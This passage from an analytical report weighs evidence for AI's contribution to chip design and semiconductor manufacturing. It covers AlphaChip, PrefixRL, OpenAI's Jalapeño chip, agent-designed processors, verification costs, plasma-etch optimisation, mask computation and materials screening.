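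Nature attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and began a second review. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor concluded in April 2024 that little needed correcting. The journal published an addendum and removed the note in September 2024. This outcome counts against the charge of misconduct, but an editorial review is not an independent reproduction of the results. The strongest public test so far came out more than a year later.

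### Where this line of work stands in 2026

Researchers are still trying to fix the reward. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many trial layouts and argues for learning the reward from human experts' layouts. Such a reward could account for factors the original formula leaves out, such as power delivery.

Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. Infobae reported in October 2026 that the company had raised $35 million and then $300 million, at a valuation of $4 billion, with Nvidia among the investors. The founders say their system optimises a whole chip at once instead of block by block and finds unusual, wavy layouts. They promise more details about these layouts later. Goldie also spoke of designing a chip in a week, which would make custom chips worthwhile for many small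 markets.

Optimising the whole chip makes sense because the boundaries between blocks limit how short the wires between them can be. But it also makes the search much harder, and AlphaChip's training became less stable on larger designs in the San Diego tests. According to Infobae, Ricursive has announced no new contracts with manufacturers and no production dates, so there is no result to compare with a baseline yet.

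### Searching for better adders

Small circuits are easier to optimise because software can build and measure each candidate in seconds. In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) at Nvidia applied reinforcement learning to adders, the circuits that add two binary numbers.

The hard part of adding is the carry. The simplest adder works like addition on paper, where each column needs the carry from the one before. It uses few gates but is slow, because a 32-bit adder has to pass the carry through 31 steps in a row. Other adders combine groups of columns in parallel and need only five levels, but they use more gates and wiring. For 32 bits, there are up to about 2^465 possible arrangements between these extremes.

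PrefixRL represents each arrangement as a pattern of points on a grid. Each move adds or removes one point, and the program repairs the pattern so that the circuit still adds correctly. Design software turns the pattern into gates, adjusts them for four speed targets, and measures area and delay. The reward is the reduction in area and in delay. The researchers trained a separate network for each of 15 weightings of area against delay. For 64-bit adders, training took about five days, with 192 processes generating and measuring circuits in parallel.

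The baselines were standard textbook adders and the best designs from earlier searches, all built with an open 45-nanometre cell library. At equal delay, PrefixRL's 32-bit adders were mostly 2 to 8% smaller than the baselines, and at most 16.0%. Its 64-bit adders were typically 12 to 20% smaller, and at most 30.2%. The largest savings came at very tight speed targets. Roy and colleagues then rebuilt seven of the adders with a commercial tool and an 8-nanometre library, and these beat the tool's own adders at all but the tightest target. The results are all for single circuits in design software, and the researchers did not optimise power.

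One of their experiments shows why the score matters. When they trained networks on a simple formula for area and delay, the resulting adders beat earlier designs according to the formula, but some of the earlier designs were better once the design software had turned all the adders into real gates. AlphaChip has a similar problem but can't solve it the same way, because evaluating one layout of a large block with commercial tools can take up to 72 hours.

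Nvidia has put such circuits into products. *AI Reinvents Chip Design*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits in the Hopper generation, and in it Dally credits PrefixRL with substantially better designs. Even if each instance contained 10,000 transistors, which is generous for an adder, together they would make up only 0.16% of the 80 billion transistors in Hopper's main chip.

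Nvidia also uses a program called NVCell to lay out standard cells. Dally says it does overnight, on one graphics chip, work that used to take a team of eight to ten people weeks or months. He gives no figure for area or power.

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Google announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the matrix unit of Google's TPU, and that its engineers had checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming chip. Google did not say how much this saved. It also acknowledged that its ordinary synthesis software had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip may have gained nothing from AlphaEvolve's change.

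Researchers at Berkeley used AlphaEvolve to design a cache replacement policy, the rule a processor uses to decide what to discard when its fast memory is full. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that in two days the system found a policy that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% in instructions per clock cycle on recordings of Google's multi-core workloads. On an older set of benchmarks that researchers had already studied heavily, it took 18 days to gain another 0.9%. Gains are harder to find in designs that people have studied for a long time, including many of the most important circuits on a chip.

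### Commercial optimisers

Most chip companies get AI optimisation from the vendors of their design software. The programs that synthesise, place and route a chip have many settings, which engineers used to tune by experience. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus run these programs many times with different settings, learn which combinations are promising and concentrate on those.

Synopsys says customers have used DSO.ai for more than 100 production tape-outs, with productivity more than three times higher and power up to 25% lower, according to Tom's Hardware. When Cadence launched Cerebrus in 2021, it advertised up to 10 times the productivity and up to 20% better power, performance and area. The vendors produced these figures to sell their products, and "up to" refers to the best case. The baseline is whatever the customer's engineers had achieved before, which may have been an early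 or hurried version. It is also unclear from the headline figures whether the savings apply to one block or a whole chip, or whether anyone measured them on a finished chip.

The number of tape-outs is more informative, because companies would not keep using a tool that made their chips worse. Independent comparisons are rare, partly because of the licence terms that Goldie and colleagues mention. Vendors have relaxed their rules somewhat since late 2022, which let the San Diego group publish its test scripts.

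### From one block to the whole chip

Shrinking one block reduces the area of the whole chip by a smaller percentage. If a block takes up 10% of a chip's area and an optimiser makes it 25% smaller, the chip becomes 2.5% smaller (0.10 × 0.25). Removing the block entirely would save only 10%. The same calculation works for power, using the block's share of the chip's power.

A faster adder raises the clock frequency only if the critical path runs through it, and the gain stops once another path becomes the slowest.

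Improving one part of a chip has the largest effect on the whole chip when that part is repeated many times. The matrix unit of an AI chip contains thousands of identical multipliers, so a saving in the multiplier's design applies to all of them. Similarly, improving a standard cell helps wherever the cell appears. But engineers have already optimised these repeated parts most carefully.

Even without dilution, AlphaChip's reported gains are small compared with the normal pace of improvement. If energy efficiency grows by about 30% a year, a 3% power saving equals about six weeks of progress. The lead over human engineers also doesn't accumulate from one TPU generation to the next, because Google measured each lead against new human layouts for the same chip. Between the v5e and Trillium, whose designs went to the factory 26 months apart, the lead in wire length grew by three percentage points.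 With wires accounting for half of switching power, this growth adds about 0.7% a year to efficiency in the blocks concerned.

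## AI across a whole chip project

AlphaChip and similar optimisers work on one block at a time, after engineers have decided what the block should do. Several companies now claim that AI shortened an entire chip project or designed a whole processor with almost no human help. The best evidence from a physical chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom for inference (running trained AI models).

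### When Jalapeño's nine months began

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and said it believed no comparable chip had ever been developed faster. How impressive this is depends on what counts as the start. The nine months began with the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a slide-by-slide account of OpenAI's talk at an August conference. In the talk, OpenAI dated the concept for the architecture to late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the hiring of the team to the tape-out in November 2025 in their SemiAnalysis article, *OpenAI Jalapeño*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had already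 worked with Broadcom for 18 months.

| Start of the count | Approximate date | Months to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Work with Broadcom | April 2024 | 19 |
| Hiring of the team | mid-2024 | 16 |
| Concept for the architecture | late 2024 | 12 |
| First RTL | February 2025 | 9 |

HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time from concept to tape-out. Jalapeño took about a year. The nine months leave out architecture work, so comparing them with the usual two to three years would overstate the speedup, at about three or four times. A better baseline is the 13 to 15 months from RTL to finished layout implied by the timeline in *Defying Moore*. By that comparison, OpenAI and Broadcom saved four to six months, or somewhat over a third, which is still remarkable for a team's first chip.

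It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI. In its June announcement, OpenAI credits its own models, close work between its hardware and software engineers, and Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon. Broadcom has built custom chips for other companies for years and owns tested designs for standard parts, such as the high-speed links between chips. Since companies reuse or license most of the RTL in a typical large chip, Jalapeño probably contains many blocks that nobody had to write or verify from scratch, though OpenAI hasn't said how many. The team also used XLS, a hardware description language that could have saved time without any AI.

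Shan and colleagues take the timeline as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, though they also mention a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Separating AI's effect from these other factors would require running the same project without AI, which nobody has done.

The most specific benefit OpenAI has described is faster feedback. Its engineers simulated AI workloads, changed the RTL, and measured the effect on speed, power and area in a continuous loop. ServeTheHome reports that they made major changes until the day they froze the RTL. Faster feedback can let a team keep changing its design for longer, which may be more useful than an earlier tape-out when AI models change every few months.

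### The gains in single blocks

OpenAI also compared some AI-designed circuits with human baselines. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists five results. AI improved a multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit number format, by 56%. It achieved a 21% improvement in a circuit that multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the products, and a 10% improvement in a 32-bit accumulator, which keeps a running total. It also shrank the matrix unit by 10% and the SIMD unit, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, by 8%.

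Only the last two percentages are explicitly about area. The 56%, 21% and 10% could refer to area, power, delay or some combination. If the 56% is a reduction in area, and the multiplier sits in the matrix unit and accounts for all of the unit's 10% saving, then these multipliers originally took up about 18% of the unit's area (10 divided by 56). That is plausible, so the 56% and 10% could both be reductions in area.

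The baseline is vague too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in October 2025 that the models had found "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised. Shan and colleagues say the comparison was with the "initial blocks", which might mean an early draft. They add that OpenAI did not clarify the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions. The AI-designed blocks were also faster and used less power than the initial ones, but OpenAI did not say by how much.

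The area saved is a smaller share of the whole chip. OpenAI has not published how much of the chip these units occupy. If the matrix units took up 30% and the SIMD units 10%, for example, the savings would total 3.8% of the chip's area. OpenAI used the saved area for more computing power.

### Where the efficiency comes from

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. OpenAI ran three public models on SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark and counted the tokens processed per second at peak throughput. On GPT-OSS 120B, Jalapeño did 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Compared with the newer GB300, it did 1.7 times as much on DeepSeek R1 and 1.5 times as much on Kimi K2.5.

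OpenAI divided each result by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by rated power shows that one GB300 package does 20 to 30% more work than one Jalapeño on the two larger models. Rated power only roughly approximates the power a chip uses. Jalapeño drew at most 550 watts in these tests, and OpenAI does not report what the Nvidia chips drew.

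OpenAI also reports much larger ratios, up to 104-fold for DeepSeek R1, at the fastest response speed the Nvidia system can reach for a single user. At that speed the GB300 loses nearly all its throughput, while Jalapeño can still serve many users at once. The comparison is fair for services that need very quick answers, but it is a poor measure of efficiency in general.

The comparison also depends on speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Jalapeño ran without it. When OpenAI compared the same Jalapeño result with a GB300 that used it, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 narrowed from 1.7-fold to 1.5-fold. Adding the technique to Jalapeño should widen the lead again.

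The chips' specifications largely explain the result. The table divides them by rated power. Most of the GB300 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

| Per kilowatt of rated power | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 3 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
| Memory | HBM4 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
| 4-bit operations (quadrillion per second) | 19 | 11 | 15–19 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 22 | 5.7 | 8–11 |

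Jalapeño is specified to do 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt as the GB300, with 3.9 times the memory bandwidth per watt. Its measured lead of 1.5 to 1.7 times is about what one would expect from the difference in arithmetic per watt alone. The newer manufacturing process probably accounts for most of that lead, since TSMC advertises power savings of about 1.5 times from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre chips. That figure applies to logic and not to memory, so the true contribution is somewhat smaller. If Blackwell had the full benefit of the newer process, Jalapeño's lead would be only 1.0 to 1.3 times, and that would be the combined effect of architecture, memory and AI.

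Shan and colleagues therefore consider Rubin the fairer comparison. At Rubin's most efficient power setting, the two chips have about the same peak arithmetic per watt. But they find that Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results, from July 2026, even though Rubin used speculative decoding. The two chips produce about the same number of tokens per dollar, partly because Broadcom's profit margin is lower than Nvidia's. OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño numbers. Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full suite, and the runs covered single requests, which are easier to optimise for than the long exchanges of AI agents.

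If the lead over Rubin holds up, most of it must come from architecture. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points to how the chip keeps data close to where it is needed. Each part of the processor has its own slice of memory, and model weights stay in place in the matrix unit while other data flows past. OpenAI has not published anything that credits AI with inventing this architecture.

AI may have contributed more through software than through circuits. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a model's attention step. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those its experts wrote. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some operating points in under two weeks. But better kernels also help existing chips, including Nvidia's, so these speedups are not an advantage of AI-designed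 hardware.

### Agents that design a processor

An agent here is a language model that runs design software, reads the results, changes the design and tries again. *Design Conductor* reported in March 2026 that such a system, built by the startup Verkor, had designed a complete processor core in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The core runs programs written for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

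1. The agent wrote a design proposal, and a second agent traced sample programs through it cycle by cycle to look for mistakes.
2. It wrote the RTL for each module, together with tests that the module had to pass.
3. It ran whole programs on the simulated core and compared every result with Spike, a trusted software model of a RISC-V processor. In one case the core carried out instructions after a jump that it should have discarded. The agent searched the recorded signals, found the faulty logic and fixed it.
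4. It ran synthesis, placement and routing, read the timing reports and revised the RTL to shorten the slowest paths.

The agent carried several variants through to finished layout before choosing the best. Its core reached 1.48 GHz, short of the specified 1.6 GHz, and scored about as well on a standard benchmark as an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011. Nobody has manufactured it, and no factory could make it as drawn because the layout uses a university model of a 7-nanometre process. The core covers 0.0028 square millimetres without its caches, so about 300,000 copies would fit on a die the size of Jalapeño's.

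Verkor lists several mistakes its agent made. The underlying models sometimes read RTL as if it were ordinary software, in which lines run one after another. One concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make a shorter critical path. When a design missed its speed target, the agent once started rebuilding the whole pipeline without looking for a simpler cause. Without an explicit limit on clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. The timing reports eventually exposed most of these errors, but Verkor still thinks experienced architects have to guide the system. The test also favoured the agent, because RISC-V has an exact reference model to check against and many public designs that a language model could have learned from.

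Other projects have since gone further in some respects. *ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that combined a small RISC-V processor with memory, a timer and several input and output ports, and took the design through the final physical checks without human help. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested techniques such as running instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents wrote the RTL and ran 115 simulations. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing agents in evenings and weekends went from an empty folder to tape-out in five weeks, with mathematical proofs for the layers of the design. Earlier systems with comparable proofs took teams of experts years. The new chip went onto a community shuttle, a service that lets many small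 designs share one set of masks.

### Redwood

The startup Architect Labs makes the boldest claim in its paper *Redwood* (2026), which describes an AI accelerator for robots and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote a specification, and an AI system produced everything else in under two weeks, including the RTL, tests, proofs and the software that runs on the chip. When the architects changed the specification, the system produced a checked new version in less than 48 hours.

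Redwood runs at only 250 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure after manufacture, and has not been taped out. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that Architect Labs used measurements from the FPGA to estimate how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it on an 8-nanometre process. Compared with measurements of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, the estimate is 1.75 times the throughput at 47% less power, or about 3.4 times the work per watt.

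Redwood runs language models with billions of parameters on an FPGA, which is good evidence that the logic works. It doesn't show that the design would reach its projected speed and power after placement and routing in a Samsung process. Using an FPGA also lets engineers fix mistakes by loading a corrected design in minutes. The 48-hour turnaround depends on this and would be impossible with a manufactured chip. Meanwhile, Nvidia has announced a successor to the rival Jetson Orin Nano for the first half of 2027, with 40% lower power than the current Super version at the same performance.

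### Nvidia and the software vendors

Nvidia uses AI more widely than any single project shows, and Dally describes the results more cautiously. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports his conversation about them with Google's Jeff Dean at Nvidia's conference in March 2026. Each time Nvidia moves its 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells to a new manufacturing process, an overnight run of NVCell replaces about ten months of work by eight engineers. This does not necessarily make a chip ready ten months sooner, because the work happens once per process and engineers can do it while architects are still planning the chips that will use the cells.

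Nvidia also trained two language models, ChipNeMo and BugNeMo, on its internal documents and the RTL of its past graphics chips. They answer engineers' questions, write short scripts for design tools and summarise bug reports. On a range of these tasks, the specialised models did at least as well as a general model five times their size. The models mostly save time for junior engineers, who would otherwise interrupt senior ones.

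Dally would like to tell a model to design a new graphics chip, then go skiing for a couple of days while it works. He said Nvidia is still "a long way" from that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. His researchers are also trying to shorten verification.

Most chip companies will get agents from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, the three dominant vendors of design software. Synopsys plans to make its latest set of seven agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026). The table gives some of the claims collected in Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026).

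| Company | Claimed gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | up to 50× | Time to validated RTL, compared with its own tools without agents |
| Cadence | over 40× | One round of RTL validation, from five weeks to under a day |
| Siemens | over 10× | Measuring the delay and power of standard cells |
| Synopsys | 2×, up to 5× in selected cases | Specification to verified RTL, compared with four to six months for a team |
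| Synopsys | 25–40% | Time spent on debugging, in early evaluations |
| Fujitsu, with Synopsys tools | 10–30% | Productivity in writing RTL |

The reported gains range from 10% to 50-fold mainly because the companies chose to measure different things. The largest gains are for single loops in which work used to stop until a person read the results and decided what to run next. The twofold gain, which would save two or three months, is a better guide to the effect on the schedule because it covers a whole stretch of the project. All the figures come from the vendors or their customers.

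Agents have achieved less in placement and routing than in writing RTL. RTL suits a language model because it is code, and a simulation gives a quick pass or fail. Physical design tools can take hours or days to return a result, which limits how many attempts an agent can learn from. The result is also usually a trade-off between speed, power and area.

### Why verification takes so long

Writing a circuit is much easier than showing that it always works. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Software can prove a single adder correct without trying every pair, but a processor is harder because its response to an input depends on everything stored in its memory cells. Simulating a large chip is also slow. At 1,000 simulated clock cycles per second, one second of operation at 1 GHz takes nearly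 twelve days to simulate.

Engineers therefore test a selection of situations and track coverage, the share of listed situations that the tests have reached. Redwood's blocks all reached 95%. But coverage only counts situations that someone thought to list, and a test can reach a situation without checking that the chip did the right thing.

In many companies, one group writes the design and another writes the tests, so if one group misreads the specification, its work will probably conflict with the other's. If the same AI model writes both, it may misread the specification the same way twice, and the faulty design will pass. An independent reference such as Spike guards against this, but a new kind of accelerator has no such reference until someone writes one. Proofs can also miss errors, because they establish only the properties that someone has stated. The vendors' agents still submit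 their work to older, deterministic checking tools, and Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys told Tom's Hardware that people would remain responsible for the crucial approvals.

An error found after tape-out costs far more to fix than one found in simulation. Even if engineers understand it immediately, making, packaging and testing the chip again takes about five or six months on an advanced process, and a full set of new masks costs tens of millions of dollars. A fix that changes only the wiring is cheaper because the factory can reuse the masks for the transistor layers. If software can work around the error, the chip may not need to be remade.

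These costs limit how much verification a company can sensibly skip. Suppose AI lets a team tape out two months earlier but makes a six-month repeat more likely. The team loses time on average if the probability of a repeat rises by more than about 33 percentage points, say from 30% to 65%. AI could also find more bugs before tape-out. If that made a repeat 20 percentage points less likely, it would save 1.2 months on average, even if verification took as long as before.

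### How much time a faster design saves

In a hypothetical 30-month project, design takes 18 months, and the work after tape-out (manufacturing, packaging, laboratory tests and raising output) takes 12. If AI halves the design time, the whole project takes 21 months, making it 1.4 times as fast. Verkor predicts that teams with its agent will tape out even the most complex chips in three to six months, which would shorten the project to 15 to 18 months. Even with no design time, the project would take 12 months, so faster design alone could make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

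The gains that vendors report for early users imply a much smaller saving. If verification takes 60% of the 18 months of design and debugging takes half of that, debugging accounts for 5.4 months. Cutting it by 25 to 40% saves 1.4 to 2.2 months, or about 5 to 7% of the project. Repeating manufacturing once, which takes six months, would add several times more time than that saves. It would also cancel two thirds of the nine months gained by halving the design time.

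Jalapeño's schedule after design is particularly long. OpenAI plans to begin using the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of that year's output coming at the end. A revised version that should do about 25% more work per watt was already in the factory in August 2026. The project runs about 34 months from the first RTL in early 2025 to the end of 2027, and design took nine of those months. If design had taken the usual 13 to 15 months and the other stages had stayed the same, the total would have been 38 to 40 months. Even if AI was responsible for all the time saved in design, it shortened the path from RTL to volume production by only 10 to 15%.

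## AI in materials, transistor and manufacturing research

Layout tools work within a fixed manufacturing process, so less leaky transistors and better-conducting wires have to come from research on materials, transistor shapes and manufacturing steps. AI could matter more here than in layout, because introducing new processes more often would make efficiency grow faster. At TSMC's advertised power savings, a new node every two years instead of every three would raise the yearly efficiency gain from 10–13% to 15–20%.

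### How a factory gets a new process

Engineers first choose a transistor structure and its materials, and simulate both. They then make test wafers with sample transistors and memory arrays, measure them, adjust the manufacturing steps and make more wafers. Each manufacturing step has a recipe, a list of machine settings such as pressure, temperature and gas flow. Once the transistors work, the main task is to find and remove the causes of defects. The last stage is risk production, early manufacturing that generally starts a year before high-volume production, according to SemiAnalysis.

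An advanced logic process has 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37% of the chips would work, compared with 90% if each step spoiled one in ten thousand. A new process therefore needs many small corrections, and engineers often can't see the effect of a correction until the wafer has finished the remaining steps.

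A wafer typically takes 120 days to pass through the factory at 2 nanometres, according to van Gerven (2025) in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, promises 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders, by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. It has not yet begun mass production, which it plans for 2027.

TSMC's N2 process shows how long a whole node takes. In April 2023, its transistors reached over 80% of their target performance, and more than half of its test memory chips worked. Volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2025, as Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*. Only seven or eight consecutive 120-day rounds fit into those two and a half years. Engineers learn more in that time by overlapping rounds and by testing a few steps without running the whole process. N2 was already well advanced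 in April 2023, so its full development took much longer than two and a half years.

TechInsights' *Cost, Cycle Time, and Carbon-Aware TCAD Development of New Technologies* (2025) puts the research cost of a leading-edge process at nearly ten billion dollars. New kinds of technology take longer to develop than new nodes. Futurum Group's *Applied Materials and TSMC Partner to Drive Semiconductor R&D Roadmap* gives a range of 10 to 15 years from idea to commercial use. At that pace, a material discovered in 2026 would reach products between 2036 and 2041.

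### The etching contest at Lam Research

Lam Research, which makes etching machines, tested how much algorithms could save on one manufacturing step. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) had engineers and algorithms compete in a simulator to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with plasma. For each recipe, they chose 11 settings and received six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, based on actual laboratory costs. Only 0.003% of random recipes met the target.

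Six professional process engineers took part. The winner, who had more than seven years' experience, met the target for $105,000. The engineers tried four recipes per batch on average, so that would pay for about 21 batches, or 84 recipes. Junior engineers spent about twice as much as senior ones to make the same progress.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next recipe by weighing its predicted quality against the model's uncertainty. The researchers ran three versions 100 times each, without giving them any prior knowledge of etching. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. The researchers stopped most losing runs at $105,000 but let one continue, and it met the target at $739,000.

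Combining the expert with an algorithm worked much better. The expert began the search, then handed the results and a narrower range of settings to the algorithm. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost was $52,000, just under half of what the expert spent alone. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little information, and a later one meant paying for more human trials that hardly helped it. The engineers progressed quickly at first but then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. They nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many.

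Much of the expert's help came from narrowing the range of settings. A random recipe from the narrower range was about 90 times as likely to meet the target as one from the full range. The researchers estimated that random guessing within the narrower range would beat the expert's cost 13% of the time, while the best algorithm without human help did so 11% of the time.

Halving the cost may not halve the time, because the algorithms tried only one recipe per batch. If half of the $52,000 paid for human batches of four recipes and half for algorithm batches of one, the combined search would take about 18 batches, only slightly fewer than the expert's 21. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at once might save more time, but none was tested in the contest.

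The contest covered a single step, and the researchers found the best handover point only by trying several. An abstract for a talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive". The algorithms also started with no knowledge of etching, a handicap that newer systems may not share, since language models are trained on a good deal of text about it. Lam said in 2023 that it was applying the lessons in its own development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023), but the study contains no results from real wafers.

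### Faster computation of masks

AI and faster computing have advanced further in lithography, the printing of patterns onto the wafer. Light blurs such small patterns, so engineers distort the shapes on the mask to make the printed image come out right, a technique called optical proximity correction. Computing the distortions for one chip's masks can take 30 million or more processor hours, according to Nvidia (2024). Many changes to the manufacturing process require revising the corrections, which can delay development.

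Nvidia's cuLitho software uses graphics chips to compute the masks for chip manufacturing. In 2024 Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting cuLitho into production, and claimed that it made the computation 40 to 60 times as fast. Most of that speed-up comes from the hardware, not AI. A generative model doubles the speed again by producing a nearly correct mask, which conventional software then finishes.

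The gain in practice looks much smaller. Nvidia (2026) reports a 20–50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" at TSMC over ordinary processors, at the same cost of ownership. The two claims probably differ because the newer one accounts for the cost of the machines. On 40,000 ordinary processors, 30 million hours of computation take about a month. If the improvement is a 20–50% cut in that time, it saves one to two weeks for each new set of masks, which is useful but short compared with the 120 days a wafer then spends in the factory.

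Faster mask computation could improve chips indirectly by making curved mask shapes more practical. These can print some patterns more accurately than shapes made only of horizontal and vertical edges. Nvidia measured a 45-fold speed-up for curved masks. But computing the same mask sooner doesn't improve the chip, and neither announcement includes figures for any resulting gain in density, speed, power or yield.

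Researchers have also begun to use language models to work on the correction recipes, which specify how the software should treat different patterns. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that has process manuals, examines the layout where errors occur, edits the recipe and gets a score from commercial software. The manuals give it some of the engineering knowledge that the algorithms in the Lam contest lacked. The task suits an agent because each trial needs only a computer. The scores come from simulation, so the recipes still need to be validated on wafers.

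### New metals and insulators

Several groups have searched by computer for a metal to replace copper in narrow wires. Their programs calculate from quantum mechanics how easily electrons move through a compound and how strongly its atoms are bound, since strongly bound atoms are less likely to drift when current flows. Maeng, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined ruthenium compounds in *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects*, and Maeng (2026) examined cobalt compounds in *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced Interconnect Materials*. Tyner, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Discovery of Topological Conductors for Nanoscale Interconnects*, looked for materials that carry much of their current along the surface, because their conductivity should fall less as wires get thinner.

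Discovered Materials, a startup in San Francisco, uses AI to search for insulators that conduct heat well, which would make stacked chips easier to cool. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) describes the company's benchmark, in which seven AI models proposed materials and ways to make them.

| Search | Examined | Promising | Furthest stage |
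|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenium compounds for wires (Maeng and colleagues) | 2,106 compounds | 61 | Simulation |
| Cobalt compounds for wires (Maeng) | 143 compounds | 13, six of them better than copper in bulk | Simulation |
| Surface conductors for wires (Tyner and colleagues) | 3,000 calculated values | Titanium sulphide, zirconium diboride and three nitrides | Simulation |
| Heat-conducting insulators (Discovered Materials) | Over 500 candidates that passed computer screening | One with a plausible recipe | First attempt to make it |

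The three searches for wire metals relied mainly on conventional physics. Tyner and colleagues suggest using their data to train machine-learning models, which could screen other compounds much faster. But a faster search would mostly add candidates to an already long list. A factory still has to deposit the new metal as a thin film at a temperature the rest of the chip can survive, and the film has to stick, last for years and withstand every later manufacturing step.

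Discovered Materials' benchmark shows that materials are much harder to make than to propose. A language model judged that only one of more than 500 candidates came with a recipe worth trying, and the company has not reported making that material. Separately, the company says it has made and tested materials for the joint between a chip and its cooler, and that they performed as well as existing products.

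Advaith Sridhar, the chief executive of Discovered Materials, thinks the laboratory work can't be sped up, according to Blasting News' *L'IA di Discovered Materials scopre materiali innovativi per raffreddare i chip* (2026). This is probably too pessimistic, because robots that prepare and measure samples around the clock could make more attempts per week, even if each film took just as long to grow. Automation would help much less with the later work of fitting a material into a thousand-step production process. The company says that moving a material from experiment to chip production can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

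For transistors, the clearest progress is in simulation speed. Nvidia's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* describes work with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, on the thin layers between a transistor's gate and its channel. One type of quantum calculation that took five days on 64 processor cores now takes about two hours on one graphics chip. TSMC uses the same software, and its chemistry simulations run 50 times as fast on average. These speedups are not evidence that the simulations have led to a better transistor.

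### Yield and waiting time

Chipmakers already use AI to help run production lines. According to Nvidia's 2026 announcement, TSMC uses machine learning to analyse hundreds of thousands of process measurements and recognise defects a few nanometres across. Nvidia says this has significantly reduced variation between wafers and improved defect detection, but gives no figures for yield.

Higher yield makes chips cheaper, but yield cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 80% to 90% gives 12.5% more working chips per wafer, and raising it from 80% to 100% would give only 25% more. More uniform transistors would also save power, but better process control can remove only part of the variation between them, because some of it comes from the random positions of atoms.

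Shorter queues in the factory could speed up development. The average time a wafer spends there equals the number of lots (groups of typically 25 wafers) in progress divided by the number started per month. With 12,000 lots in progress and 4,000 started each month, a wafer takes three months. If better scheduling allowed the same output with 8,000 lots in progress, it would take two, and engineers would learn from each test wafer a month sooner. TSMC already uses graphics chips to compute its schedules, and Nvidia reports "notable improvements in fab productivity" but gives no figure.

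### Could simulation replace test wafers?

David Fried, who co-wrote the etching study, is a vice president at Lam, which sells simulation software. In an article for SEMI, an industry association, he argues that such software lets engineers simulate the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months, and that this brings new processes to market months earlier.

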